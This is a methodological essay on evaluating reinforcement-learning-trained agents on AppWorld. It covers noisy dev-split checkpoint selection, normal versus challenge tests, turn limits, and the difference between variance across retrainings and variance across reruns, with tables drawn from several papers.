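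A checkpoint that scores 74% on the dev split between neighbours at 70% probably got lucky, because a few updates rarely make an agent much better and then worse again. This is one reason to look at a stretch of the dev curve instead of its highest point. On Enigmata, Xu and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the last fifth of training. Among the eight models trained separately with tuned settings, the one with the best dev average scored 78.0% on the test, and the one with the worst scored 73.0%. Such averages are clearly informative, although Enigmata's dev set, with 229 puzzles, is four times the size of AppWorld's.

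### Acting on noisy scores during training

Population-Based Post-Training uses dev scores during training. On AppWorld, Xu and colleagues train eight copies of a model in parallel, which they call learners, and score each on 55 dev tasks with two attempts per task. A learner that does badly can be overwritten with the weights of a better one. It then continues training with slightly changed settings.

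Because these scores are noisy, Xu and colleagues replace learners more cautiously than earlier methods of this kind. After each dev score, the procedure has four steps:

1. It compares the learner with the others at the same amount of computing time, so that a slow learner isn't compared with one that has trained for longer.
2. It leaves the learner alone unless it is among the bottom two of the eight.
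3. It replaces a bottom learner only if it trails the best one by more than the standard deviation of the eight scores and by more than 5% of the best score. With a smaller gap, it may change the learner's settings but keep its weights.
4. After a replacement or a change of settings, it waits for at least 40 minutes and two training iterations before it can act on that learner again.

Even with its two conditions, the third step would often replace a learner that was merely unlucky. The lowest score in any group trails the highest by more than one standard deviation, so only the 5% condition matters for the worst learner. If the best learner scores 70%, 5% of that is 3.5 points, or about four of the 110 attempts. With the rerun spread assumed above, the best and worst of eight equally good learners would be about 4.6 points apart on average (own calculation).

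Such a mistake does little harm. The unlucky learner receives the weights of another that is about as good, and the population loses some variety. A mistaken choice at the end of training matters more, because one checkpoint then represents the whole run. Xu and colleagues also choose the replacement at random from the top three learners and up to ten earlier checkpoints that scored at least as well as the current best, so that the luckiest score doesn't determine the choice by itself.

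The earlier checkpoints also let the population recover from a collapse. On Enigmata, with the aggressive settings that ruined the eight separate models, a population that could replace learners but not change their settings averaged 70.1% on the test late in training. One that could also change them averaged 76.4%, so most of the recovery evidently came from going back to a good checkpoint.

On AppWorld too, Population-Based Post-Training had higher average dev and test scores than eight separate training runs with the same computing time. The averages include all eight learners, so they aren't inflated by selecting only the best one.

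### The highest dev score or a fixed step

One practical argument for choosing the checkpoint with the best dev score is that anyone using the agent would keep only that version, so its score is the relevant one. A method whose score peaks at step 40 and then drops sharply is still useful if training stops there.

Pu and colleagues object to early stopping because it limits how much an agent can learn, which then looks like a limit of reinforcement learning itself. This objection is fair when a run ends at the first bad dev score. It applies less to finishing the run and then choosing a checkpoint, because one that improves late can still be chosen.

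The more serious problem with choosing the best checkpoint is that the results table no longer shows how training went. Chen and colleagues report that training of the unstable variant of LOOP diverged before performance could peak. Because the table uses the best checkpoint saved along the way, the variant still averages 48.9% on the normal test over three trainings, almost ten points above the untrained model, and looks like a mediocre method that works. The only sign of the problem in the table is a standard deviation of 7.6 points between trainings, the largest of any variant.

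Chen and colleagues made one exception to their rule, and it had the opposite effect. They fine-tuned a model on AppWorld's own solutions to the training tasks. Its scores first fell on every split. It then memorised the training solutions and became nearly perfect on those tasks, but hardly recovered on dev or the tests. They report an epoch from after the training score had recovered, when the model solved 6.2% of the normal test, compared with 39.2% for the untrained model. The best dev checkpoint would presumably have come very early and scored much higher. The 6.2% helps show what this kind of training does to a model, but it isn't comparable with the other scores in the same table.

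Choosing the best checkpoint also favours methods that score more checkpoints on the dev split. If all checkpoints were equally good, the winning dev score would be about 3.9 points too high with fifteen checkpoints and 5.5 points too high with ninety. A fresh test removes that excess, but if the checkpoints really differ, choosing from more of them also raises the expected test score. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and dev and test scores have a correlation of 0.5, going from fifteen to ninety candidates adds about 0.7 points (own calculation). The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike. Two methods should still get the same number of dev evaluations, and a paper should report that number.

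A fixed step avoids both problems. Every method gets one checkpoint, and if a method collapses before that step, its score reflects the collapse. But the result then depends on which step is chosen. At step 70, Pu and colleagues' runs with and without the anchor would have looked much alike, while at step 90 they differ by 7.0 points on the normal test. The paper gives no reason for choosing step 90. A fixed step rules out selection only if the researchers choose it before they see the curves.

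Comparing runs at the same step doesn't ensure that they are equally trained either. By step 90, the variant with 8 attempts per task had trained on a quarter as many attempts as the main run, and 93.1% of its training attempts succeeded, compared with 99.7% for the main run. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the variant may have been less far along, and treat the 16.4 points it lost on the normal test as an upper limit on the effect of smaller groups of attempts. A method that learns fast and peaks early has the opposite problem, because a late fixed step comes after its best point.

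The rule for choosing a checkpoint could also affect which training techniques seem to help. Chen and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the base model slightly hurt GRPO, one of the algorithms they tested, which scored 58.0% with the penalty and 59.0% without it. Pu and colleagues found a benefit of 7.0 points. The penalty is meant to prevent damage late in training, and choosing the best dev checkpoint can avoid that damage in a way that choosing a fixed late step can't. I doubt this explains the whole disagreement. Without the penalty, the dev score levelled off instead of falling, so an earlier checkpoint would not have recovered much of the lost score. The two papers also used different models, numbers of attempts and training tasks, and a one-point difference is small compared with the noise.

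Papers could report the scores of both the best dev checkpoint and the last one, along with the dev curve. If the two scores are close, it hardly matters which checkpoint is used. A large gap means training is unstable, which anyone planning to use the method would want to know.

### Choosing for apps the dev split doesn't contain

The challenge test uses two apps, Amazon and Gmail, that don't appear in the training, dev or normal test tasks. Dev scores can therefore show that a checkpoint has improved on familiar apps, but not that it handles unfamiliar ones better. Late in training, an agent may start to rely on remembered details of particular apps instead of reading the documentation. Its dev score could then keep rising while its challenge score falls, so the best checkpoint for the challenge test would come earlier than the best one for dev.

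Methods with similar scores on familiar apps can score very differently on the challenge test. Chen and colleagues tested expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts, and GRPO without the penalty. The best dev checkpoint from expert iteration scored 58.3% on the normal test and 32.8% on the challenge test, while the best from GRPO scored 59.0% and 42.7%. Chen and colleagues also noticed that expert iteration overfitted more to the training data, which is consistent with some gains not carrying over to new apps.

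The order of two methods can also reverse between the normal and challenge tests. With the largest of the three models in *ProCredit*, the RLOO algorithm scored higher than GRPO on the normal test (78.5% vs. 75.0%) but lower on the challenge test (63.1% vs. 66.7%). Each figure is an average over three trainings, and GRPO's challenge scores varied by 3.7 points between them, so the second difference is less certain than the first. Still, the method with the highest TGC on the normal test also had the highest on the challenge test at all three model sizes.

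None of these comparisons is between checkpoints of the same run, which resemble each other far more than two methods do. That comparison requires a dev score and a challenge score for many checkpoints from one run. Xu and colleagues collected both scores for roughly 40 checkpoints per learner (own calculation), running the normal and challenge tests every three or four iterations on checkpoints that also had a dev score. But their training curves average over the learners, so they don't show whether the checkpoint that did best on dev also did best on the challenge test.

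Until someone reports that relationship, I would trust the dev split to rule out collapsed checkpoints for the challenge test, but not to choose between two good ones. An agent that can no longer operate familiar apps is unlikely to manage new ones. Researchers who care mainly about new apps could keep all tasks that involve one app out of training and use them as a second dev split, though this would significantly shrink a training set of only 30 scenarios.

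### One dev split for many decisions

Choosing a checkpoint is often the last of many decisions based on the same 57 tasks. Before the main run, researchers try prompts, learning rates, turn limits and sets of training tasks, and keep what works. Xu and colleagues tuned their starting settings by hand over several trial runs. Chen and colleagues experimented with the set of training tasks, and for one algorithm they tried several values of a setting and kept the value that gave the most stable training. Researchers rarely report how many such trials they ran, and many don't say which scores guided them.

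This reuse is unusually easy to see in Population-Based Post-Training because it automates the search. On AppWorld, it can change 23 settings, and its eight learners receive roughly a thousand dev scores during training (own calculation). One of the settings is the evaluation temperature, which can vary between 0.05 and 0.75. Each learner is tested at its current temperature, while the separately trained models stay at 0.1. Some of the method's advantage could therefore come from better evaluation settings rather than better weights. That is a different kind of improvement, but a legitimate one, since the search never uses test scores.

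Prompts need particular care because they are so quick to change. A new training run can take days, but testing a new wording takes only one pass over the dev split, so it is easy to try fifty. Hu and Tang's experiments showed how much such rewriting can inflate scores on a small set. Xu and colleagues have made a first attempt at letting a language model change prompts and the software around the agent during training. They found it fragile, but if such systems improve, they will overfit a small dev split much faster than people do.

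The drop from dev to test can be a misleading measure of this damage. In Pu and colleagues' results, the main run of the full method scored 7.8 points lower on the normal test than on dev, while the six variants dropped by 8.3 to 11.0 points. If tuning were to blame, the full method should have dropped the most. The 57 or so dev tasks are probably easier than the 168 test tasks. With so few dev tasks, a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

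Reusing the dev split doesn't bias the test score, as long as every decision is final before the test. It isn't always clear that this condition was met. Wang and colleagues train their agent on pairs of tasks from the same scenario, and they also tried all three variants in a row. One reason they give for choosing pairs is that the longer chain performed worse. They report normal-test scores of 70.6% TGC and 54.8% SGC for the longer chain, compared with 72.0% and 60.7% for pairs. If those scores guided the choice, the normal test served as a dev split for that decision.

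## What the normal and challenge tests each measure

The checkpoint chosen on the dev split is evaluated on a normal test and a challenge test. The challenge test is harder because its tasks are longer and more complex, and because they involve new apps. An agent must handle both difficulties to score high, but either one could cause a low score. If an agent scores 80% on the normal test and 55% on the challenge test, we can't tell from these scores whether it struggles with long, complex tasks or with unfamiliar apps.

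Complexity alone can lower scores substantially. The small models in the model-merging study failed nearly all of the normal test's level-3 tasks, which need only familiar apps. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect with stronger models. On its generated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long sequences of tool calls than on those with short ones. Long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways too, so length may not be the whole cause.

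Separating the effect of task complexity from the effect of new apps requires simple and complex tasks in both familiar and new apps. Researchers could approximate this by comparing tasks of the same difficulty level across the two tests, or by reporting scores app by app. These scores would be less precise because each covers fewer tasks. The normal test has only 63 level-3 tasks, so a score of 60% on them has a standard error of about 6 points, and more once the correlation between variants is included.

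### Trained agents on both tests

The next table gives scores on both tests for several agents, with the size of the model in billions of parameters (B) and the turn limit. Two of the agents come from Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*. They trained a small model with GRPO and with their own method, SGCD. In SGCD, a stronger language model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and its summary helps determine which parts of an attempt get extra weight in the update. The figures for LOOP, SAGE and ESAT are those that Pu and colleagues list. (ESAT fine-tunes a model on generated tasks with simulated app responses.)

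| Agent | Model | Turn limit | Normal | Challenge | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Qwen3.5, 4B | 30 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| GRPO | Qwen3.5, 4B | 30 | 42.9 | 24.7 | 2.3 |
| SGCD | Qwen3.5, 4B | 30 | 45.6 | 27.0 | 2.3 |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5, 32B | – | 72.6 | 47.2 | 3.0 |
| SAGE | Qwen2.5, 32B | – | 72.0 | 50.1 | 2.6 |
| ESAT | Qwen3, 14B | – | 75.2 | 58.5 | 2.2 |
| Untrained | Qwen3, 14B | 100 | 32.4 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
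| CANOPY, average of four runs | Qwen3, 14B | 100 | 83.2 | 66.1 | 2.5 |
| CANOPY, leaderboard run | Qwen3, 14B | 100 | 86.9 | 67.6 | 3.2 |
| *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, best scores | 32B | – | 79 | 71 | 1.5 |

(A dash means that the published figure has no turn limit beside it. The odds ratios are own calculations, explained below.)

The two strongest agents each lead on one test. CANOPY's leaderboard run is 7.9 points ahead on the normal test, and the agent from *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* is 3.4 points ahead on the challenge test. Both solve about 73% of all 585 tasks, while a plain average of the two percentages puts CANOPY two points ahead (own calculation). Their ranking therefore depends on how much weight each test gets, and the benchmark gives no basis for choosing the weights. The normal test matters more for someone who wants an agent for a fixed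 set of apps, and the challenge test for someone who expects to add apps.

Neither lead is very secure. If the two agents disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the normal-test lead is about two standard errors and the challenge-test lead about 1.4, without adjusting for correlated variants (own calculation). The scores of 79 and 71 are also the best among several training seeds, and CANOPY's 86.9 came from a lucky run of a checkpoint that averaged 83.2.

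The gap in points between the two tests is hard to compare across agents because it depends on how good the agent is. The untrained 4B model scores 12.5 points lower on the challenge test and LOOP scores 25.4 points lower, but the 4B model loses over half of its score and LOOP about a third. The odds of success, or the number of tasks solved for each task failed, give a fairer comparison. Averaged over four runs, CANOPY solves 4.95 tasks for each failure on the normal test and 1.95 on the challenge test, a ratio of 2.5.

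Most of the gap seems to exist before training, which points to harder tasks rather than a lack of practice with the new apps. An untrained model has not practised on any of AppWorld's apps, so if unfamiliar apps were the main reason for the gap, the ratio should start near 1 and grow as the agent gets used to the training apps. It is already 2.0 for the untrained 14B model and 2.5 for the untrained 4B model. After training, it is 2.5 for the 14B model at the same turn limit and 2.3 for the 4B model. Each ratio has a standard error of roughly 30%, so neither change means much.

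This argument has two weak points. An odds ratio can change as an agent improves, even if the tests differ only in difficulty. The challenge test's extra apps, Amazon and Gmail, may also be harder than the others for both trained and untrained agents to operate, which would count as difficulty here even though it comes from the apps.

The challenge test clearly shows that training carries over to tasks that involve apps the agent didn't train on. With a limit of 100 turns, training raised the 14B model's score by 50.8 points on the normal test and 46.4 points on the challenge test. An agent that had only memorised the details of its training apps could not have gained nearly as much on the challenge test. The model must have learned something more general, such as reading the documentation before calling a function, or recovering from an error message.

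### The same agent with more turns

Long tasks run into the turn limit more often than short ones, so the gap between normal and challenge scores depends partly on the limit the researchers choose. Pu and colleagues measured this effect by running one checkpoint four times under each of two limits.

| Limit on turns and context | Normal, mean@4 | Normal, best@4 | Challenge, mean@4 | Challenge, best@4 |
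|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns, 32,000 tokens | 79.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| 100 turns, 61,000 tokens | 83.2 | 93.5 | 66.1 | 82.5 |

Both rows use the same weights. The higher limit adds 3.7 points on the normal test and 11.5 on the challenge test, which narrows the gap between them from 24.9 points to 17.1. Nearly a third of the original gap therefore came from the evaluation settings rather than from anything the agent had failed to learn.

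The best@4 scores show the same pattern. With the lower limit of 50 turns, all four attempts failed on about 135 of the 417 challenge tasks. With the higher limit, that number fell to 73 (own calculation). The agent could therefore do about 60 more tasks when it had more turns, though a reader of the 50-turn results might have concluded that it couldn't use the new apps in those tasks.

Pu and colleagues also changed how the model samples its output, along with the turn limit and context. The 50-turn runs used the training temperature of 0.9, while the 100-turn runs used 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. The lower temperature could matter more in a long task, where each step is another chance to go wrong. Evaluating 50 turns at the lower temperature and 100 turns at the higher one would separate the effects without any training.

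The turn limit seems to have mattered more than the context limit, at least on the training tasks. In the training logs, the average attempt used 42.5 of its 50 turns, and only 0.18% of attempts filled the context. Challenge tasks may need more context, since an agent has to read more documentation for apps it doesn't know.

Extra turns seem to help with any task the agent finds difficult, whether or not it involves new apps. With the higher turn limit, the untrained model went from 22.8% to 32.4% on the normal test, a 1.6-fold increase in its odds of success. The trained agent's odds also rose 1.6-fold on the challenge test, but only 1.3-fold on the normal test, where it had less trouble to begin with (own calculation). In Pu and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty, most of the gain came from level-3 tasks and unseen apps, while the easy levels had little room for improvement.

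The right turn limit depends on how the agent will be used. A company that pays for every token may care more about what an agent can do in 50 turns, while a user who leaves an agent running overnight may not care how many turns it takes. But the limit needs to appear beside the score. Ding and colleagues allow 30 turns, and Xu and colleagues allow 30 in training and 50 in evaluation. CANOPY gained 11.5 points from different settings, more than three times the gap between its score and the 71% in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*.

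### When a paper reports only the normal test

Pu and colleagues compare 19 agents and report no challenge score for eight of them. Skipping the challenge test saves money, because it has more tasks and they take longer.

Reporting only the normal score can hide more when the systems being compared use different underlying models. LOOP, SAGE and GVPO, another reinforcement-learning method, all train the same 32B model. They score 72.0% to 72.6% on the normal test and 47.2% to 50.1% on the challenge test, so for these three the normal score alone would have been a decent guide. CUGA, a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4.1 without further training, scores 73.2% on the normal test, close to the other three, but 57.6% on the challenge test, which is 7.5 to 10.4 points higher.

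The omission also affects claims about training techniques. Pu and colleagues report their main method on both tests but the six variants only on dev and the normal test. Their evidence for the anchor to the base model, and for including the hardest training tasks, therefore covers only familiar apps. The anchor might well matter more for new apps, since it keeps the model closer to its general abilities, but we can't tell from these results.

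Ding and colleagues do report both tests for SGCD, for GRPO and for three altered versions of SGCD. The five rank in the same order on each test, and the gap between the tests is always between 17.6 and 18.6 points. This looks like independent confirmation that SGCD is slightly better than GRPO, by 2.7 points on one test and 2.3 on the other. It is weaker than that, because each method had a single training run and the same checkpoint took both tests. A training seed that happened to turn out well would raise both scores. Two tests protect against a lucky set of tasks, but only more training runs protect against a lucky model. (SGCD's 45.6% doesn't match a whole number of tasks either: 76 of 168 is 45.2% and 77 is 45.8%. Ding and colleagues describe their scores as the official evaluator's aggregates, not fractions reconstructed from counts.)

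The normal test may also fail to separate the strongest agents. CANOPY's leaderboard run failed 22 of the 168 normal tasks, and ASSAY, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed 18. A few ambiguous instructions or faulty checks could account for that four-task difference. CANOPY's run failed 135 tasks on the challenge test, which leaves far more room to tell a better agent from a worse one. That room is shrinking, since one system has a reported score of 98% on both tests under a more permissive protocol.

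SGC has more room for improvement than TGC. CANOPY completes all three variants in 80.4% of the normal test's scenarios and 50.4% of the challenge test's. On the challenge test, CANOPY leads ESAT by 9.1 points in TGC but only 2.9 in SGC, because its extra successes are often in scenarios where it still fails another variant.

### Harder tasks in familiar apps

One response to high scores is to write harder tasks. Keren and colleagues automated this with a method called TASTE, which starts from sequences of tool calls instead of from stories about users. For AppWorld, it works in four steps:

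1. It extracts the interface calls from the solutions to 147 training and dev tasks, and learns which calls plausibly follow each other.
2. It samples many new sequences, groups similar ones and picks a representative of each group.
3. A language model turns the selected sequences into 50 "base" tasks, each with a working solution.
4. It makes the tasks harder, using Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agents to make them harder for.

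Since the calls come from training and dev solutions, the new tasks should need no unfamiliar apps, so they complement the challenge test, which changes apps and difficulty at the same time. Keren and colleagues ran four agents once on each set, with a limit of 50 steps, and also on 24 tasks from AppWorld's normal test.

| Agent | 50 base tasks | 50 hardened tasks | Relative drop from base | 24 normal-test tasks |
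|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84 | 60 | 28.6% | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 56 | 34.9% | 88 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 84 | 54 | 35.7% | 42 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84 | 50 | 40.5% | 75 |

The relative drops of 28.6% to 40.5% correspond to 24 to 34 points. With 50 tasks in each set, that is roughly three to four standard errors (own calculation), so the hardening clearly worked. It also worked on the two DeepSeek models, which it had not targeted.

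But the drops are relative to TASTE's own base tasks, not AppWorld's. DeepSeek-3.1 did better on the hardened tasks than on the 24 original AppWorld tasks. With only 24 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, so this may be chance, but it gives little reason to think the hardened set is harder than AppWorld for every agent.

The hardened tasks also separate the agents poorly. Keren and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should distinguish levels of ability, and the four agents' scores span 46 points on the original tasks. They span only two points on the base tasks and ten on the hardened tasks, and each of these scores has a standard error of about seven points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest on the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardened ones, but a single run on 50 tasks can't establish that order.

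Keren and colleagues conclude from their wider results that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation and not robust ability. The point about saturation is fair, because a test that nearly every strong agent passes can't be used to rank strong agents. But a lower score on harder tasks isn't enough to show that an agent lacks robust ability, because harder tasks are designed to lower scores. An agent that solves 86% of ordinary requests and 56% of deliberately confusing ones may still be useful to someone who makes ordinary requests. The lower score matters to the extent that real requests resemble the confusing ones.

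In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) make AppWorld harder in a way that better isolates the cause. They start from complete AppWorld tasks and introduce a gap that only the user can fill, by deleting a detail from the request, making the request impossible to carry out, or creating a situation in which the agent should ask for approval before it acts. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed list of facts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the 516 tasks and 35.7% of the 210 that combine several kinds of gap.

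The more informative result is for GPT-5.5, which solved 41.8% of the tasks in the ordinary way and 78.1% when the researchers gave it the missing knowledge. The apps are the same in both conditions, so the 36-point difference measures how much the agent's score fell because it had to find out what the user wanted. The difference between scores on AppWorld's two tests doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar apps in this way. An experiment that did would keep the task fixed and change only the app, for example by having an agent find a receipt once in a familiar email app and once in Gmail.

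### Other ways to hold out tasks

A held-out test can only show whether an agent can handle the differences between training and test. In AppWorld's normal test, the main difference is the request. Gaia2 is another benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, with email, chat, calendar and contacts. Its scenarios take place in separate simulated worlds called universes, each with its own user data, and Xu and colleagues split the scenarios by universe. Six universes provide 458 scenarios for training, two provide 153 for validation, and two more provide 189 for testing. All three splits have the same apps and tools.

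A good score on this test shows that an agent can work with another person's data and hasn't just memorised particular contacts and messages. This is a realistic requirement, since a company trains an assistant once and then gives it to many users. The test doesn't measure how well an agent handles new apps. Its 189 scenarios also come from only two universes, so if one of them happens to have an unusually tidy calendar, half the test may become easier. Estimating how agents do in new universes in general would require many more universes, even with fewer scenarios in each.

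AndroidWorld, a benchmark in which agents tap and type on a simulated phone, has 116 test tasks in 20 apps and no separate, harder test. In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 9B model on 2,000 AndroidWorld tasks, among others, and it scored 80.2% on the test. If the training and test tasks use the same apps, this score, like AppWorld's normal score, doesn't measure how well the agent would do in an app it has never used.

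Instead of using a challenge test, *MobileRL* divides the tasks by the number of steps they need, from ten or fewer to more than 30. Training helped at every level, and most on the complex tasks. AppWorld papers could provide a similar breakdown for both tests, since it shows the effect of length without the complication of new apps. The sample size is again a drawback, because the four levels average only 29 tasks each, and a score of 60% on 29 tasks has a standard error of nine points.

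A test from outside the training environment can reveal losses that a test from the same environment can't. *MobileRL* also evaluated its models on AndroidControl, a fixed collection of recorded phone tasks that was part of the earlier fine-tuning but not of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the 9B model's success rate on AndroidWorld from 66.2% to 80.2%, but lowered its success rate on AndroidControl's harder setting from 77.5% to 73.9%. The 7B model's success rate on that setting fell from 72.8% to 71.3%. The models may have forgotten some of what they learned in fine-tuning. They may also have found other good ways to do the tasks, which a test based on fixed recordings can count as mistakes.

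## Means and standard deviations: rerunning one model and retraining it

On AppWorld's normal test, Chen and colleagues' training method, LOOP, scores 71.3 ± 1.3, and the method in *ProCredit* scores 71.5 ± 0.5 with the smallest of the paper's three models. Both ± figures are standard deviations, but they come from different kinds of experiment. Chen and colleagues ran one trained checkpoint on the test five times, so the 1.3 shows how much the score varies when the same model samples different code. The 0.5 comes from three separate training runs, so it also includes variation between the trained models.

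Results reported over several "seeds" can mean that either the training or only the evaluation was repeated. *TGRL* (2026), which trains models on maths problems, reports averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, but it trains each method once and repeats only the evaluation. These repeats can support its conclusion that the improvements are robust to evaluation variance.

### LOOP with one training and with three

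Chen and colleagues' main table covers only the best training run of each reinforcement-learning method. In an appendix, they report three training runs for most of these methods. They evaluated the checkpoint that scored best on the dev split from each training run five times, for a total of fifteen evaluation runs per method.

| Method | Normal, one checkpoint | Normal, three trainings | Challenge, one checkpoint | Challenge, three trainings |
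|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.2 ± 3.5 | – | 21.0 ± 1.4 | – |
| RLOO | 57.2 ± 2.6 | 56.3 ± 3.1 | 36.7 ± 1.6 | 31.9 ± 3.9 |
| GRPO | 58.0 ± 1.8 | 58.0 ± 2.3 | 39.5 ± 1.9 | 38.1 ± 2.2 |
| GRPO without its penalty term | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 2.8 | 42.7 ± 1.3 | 39.3 ± 3.2 |
| LOOP | 71.3 ± 1.3 | 66.4 ± 4.8 | 45.7 ± 1.3 | 41.7 ± 3.4 |

The one-checkpoint columns are strong evidence about these particular models. LOOP's checkpoint leads the one from GRPO without the penalty by 12.3 points on the normal test, about 14 times the standard error from reruns. On the challenge test it leads by 3.0 points, or 3.7 standard errors (own calculation). Rerunning both checkpoints on the same tasks would almost certainly put LOOP's ahead again, which is useful to know when choosing one to download.

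The evidence that LOOP would win again after retraining, which matters to a researcher choosing a training method, is much weaker. Over three trainings, LOOP's lead on the normal test shrinks to 6.2 points, with a standard error of 3.2. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to 16 points (own calculation). On the challenge test the lead is 2.4 points, less than one standard error. Chen and colleagues write that LOOP significantly outperforms the other methods, but the results from three trainings don't establish statistical significance. LOOP is still the most likely to win, since it has the highest average on both tests.

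The evidence that training helps is much stronger. LOOP's three training runs average 27 points above the untrained model on the normal test, more than five times the spread between them. The untrained model needs no second column because it is a fixed, published set of weights, so rerunning it covers everything that could vary on these tasks.

### ProCredit's gains by model size

ProCredit is a training method that reruns a task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass. An agent that changes one alarm correctly but forgets another therefore gets some credit for the correct change. *ProCredit* compares this method with six others at three model sizes, using three training runs for each combination of method and size.

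Four of the six rivals, including GRPO, reward only the final outcome. The next table shows GRPO and the best of these four in each row.

| Model | Test | ProCredit | GRPO | Lead over GRPO | Best outcome-only method | Lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Normal | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 5.2 | DAPO, 67.5 ± 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 9B | Normal | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 5.4 | DAPO, 77.0 ± 4.5 | 1.2 |
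| 35B | Normal | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 0.6 | 3.7 | RLOO, 78.5 ± 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4B | Challenge | 53.0 ± 0.5 | 46.5 ± 0.7 | 6.5 | DAPO, 49.1 ± 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 9B | Challenge | 63.9 ± 0.5 | 60.8 ± 2.4 | 3.1 | DAPO, 63.1 ± 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 35B | Challenge | 68.1 ± 4.0 | 66.7 ± 3.7 | 1.4 | GRPO, 66.7 ± 3.7 | 1.4 |

ProCredit's lead over GRPO is larger than both methods' standard deviations in five of the six rows. Its lead over the best outcome-only method is never larger than both standard deviations. So the results support the claim that ProCredit improves on plain GRPO, at least for the smaller models, but they don't show a clear difference between it and DAPO or RLOO.

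The very small standard deviations are somewhat suspect, because three training runs can land close together by luck. On the normal test, the 4B results of the seven methods have standard deviations from 0.5 to 5.6 points. If the true spread is the same for all seven, the best estimate of it is the pooled value, 3.7 points. At least one of the seven would then show a spread as small as 0.5 about 11% of the time. With the pooled value, the 5.2-point lead over GRPO is 1.7 standard errors, and the lead over the average of all six rivals is 2.5 standard errors (own calculation).

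ProCredit has the highest TGC on both tests at all three model sizes, which is stronger evidence than any single row provides. If the seven methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 343, even counting the two tests as one (own calculation). However, the other methods kept the settings from their original papers, and if those settings are unsuitable here, running more seeds would not correct for that.

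One of those settings, the discount, mattered more than any choice of method. It cuts the credit for an early turn by 5% for every turn that follows before the reward. GiGPO, another rival, uses it by default. At 35B, GiGPO scored 57.0 ± 3.3 on the normal test with the discount and 74.4 ± 5.2 without it, so a reader who saw only the main table could have taken it for a bad method. ProCredit fell from 78.7 ± 0.9 to 65.1 ± 7.4 with the same discount. These gaps of 17 and 14 points are well outside the spread between trainings.

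### What has to be repeated

The unit of replication is what a researcher must repeat in full to test a claim. This is an evaluation run if the claim is about a checkpoint, but if the claim is about a training method, it is the whole procedure of training the starting model and choosing a checkpoint on the dev split.

The arithmetic shows why one can't stand in for the other. Let t be the standard deviation between trainings and r the standard deviation between evaluation runs of one checkpoint. With S trainings and R evaluation runs of each, the variance of the average score is t²/S + r²/(S × R). More evaluation runs shrink only the second term. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) uses a similar split for another kind of neural network, and finds that scores from a single seed become less reliable when the part between trainings is large. LOOP's figures on the normal test, t = 4.8 and r = 1.3,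 give these standard errors for the method's average on the same tasks:

| Trainings | Evaluation runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.3 |

(Own calculation.)

Increasing the number of evaluation runs from five to a hundred makes no visible difference. Fifteen evaluation runs are far more useful when spread over fifteen trainings than over three, but this requires five times as much training.

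Adding more test tasks doesn't solve the problem either. LOOP's trainings still differ by 3.4 points on the larger challenge test. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times to give accurate answers and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own training, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. A researcher who ran only one of these trainings could have published a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about the training objective.

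Checkpoints from one training run share its early randomness, so fifteen checkpoints don't count as fifteen independent runs. Nor do segments of a run that stops and resumes count as separate runs. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) states that its resumed segments are not additional seeds and that each of its main results comes from one training run. The eight learners in Population-Based Post-Training copy each other's weights, so they aren't independent replications. Repeating that method requires training a new population.

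Reinforcement-learning researchers have known about this problem for years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2018 Henderson and colleagues trained standard algorithms on simulated robots, changing only the seed, and got learning curves that didn't overlap. Agarwal and colleagues later found that comparing averages of five runs on a set of Atari games gave a false positive more than half the time.

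Language models don't always vary this much. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical trainings of a coding agent, whose average scores differed by about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. Much of that difference was evaluation noise. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed of a fine-tuning run and found about twice as much variation as the usual sampling error bar covers. The coding agent's trainings all started from a model that had already learned from a stronger model's attempts, which may have left them less room to diverge. AppWorld trainings often start from a model that fails most tasks, so a small spread in another project is a poor reason to skip the second training.

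### One training per variant

Pu and colleagues trained their full method, CANOPY, and six variants once each. Each variant had one component changed. They say their computing budget didn't allow more seeds, and they don't claim any particular level of confidence in the differences. The table shows how far each variant scored below the full method on the normal test.

| Change to the method | Change in score | In standard deviations, if trainings vary by 3.7 points |
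|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for passing some checks | −1.8 | 0.3 |
| Attempts weighted equally, whatever their length | −5.4 | 1.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | −6.0 | 1.1 |
| No anchor to the base model | −7.0 | 1.3 |
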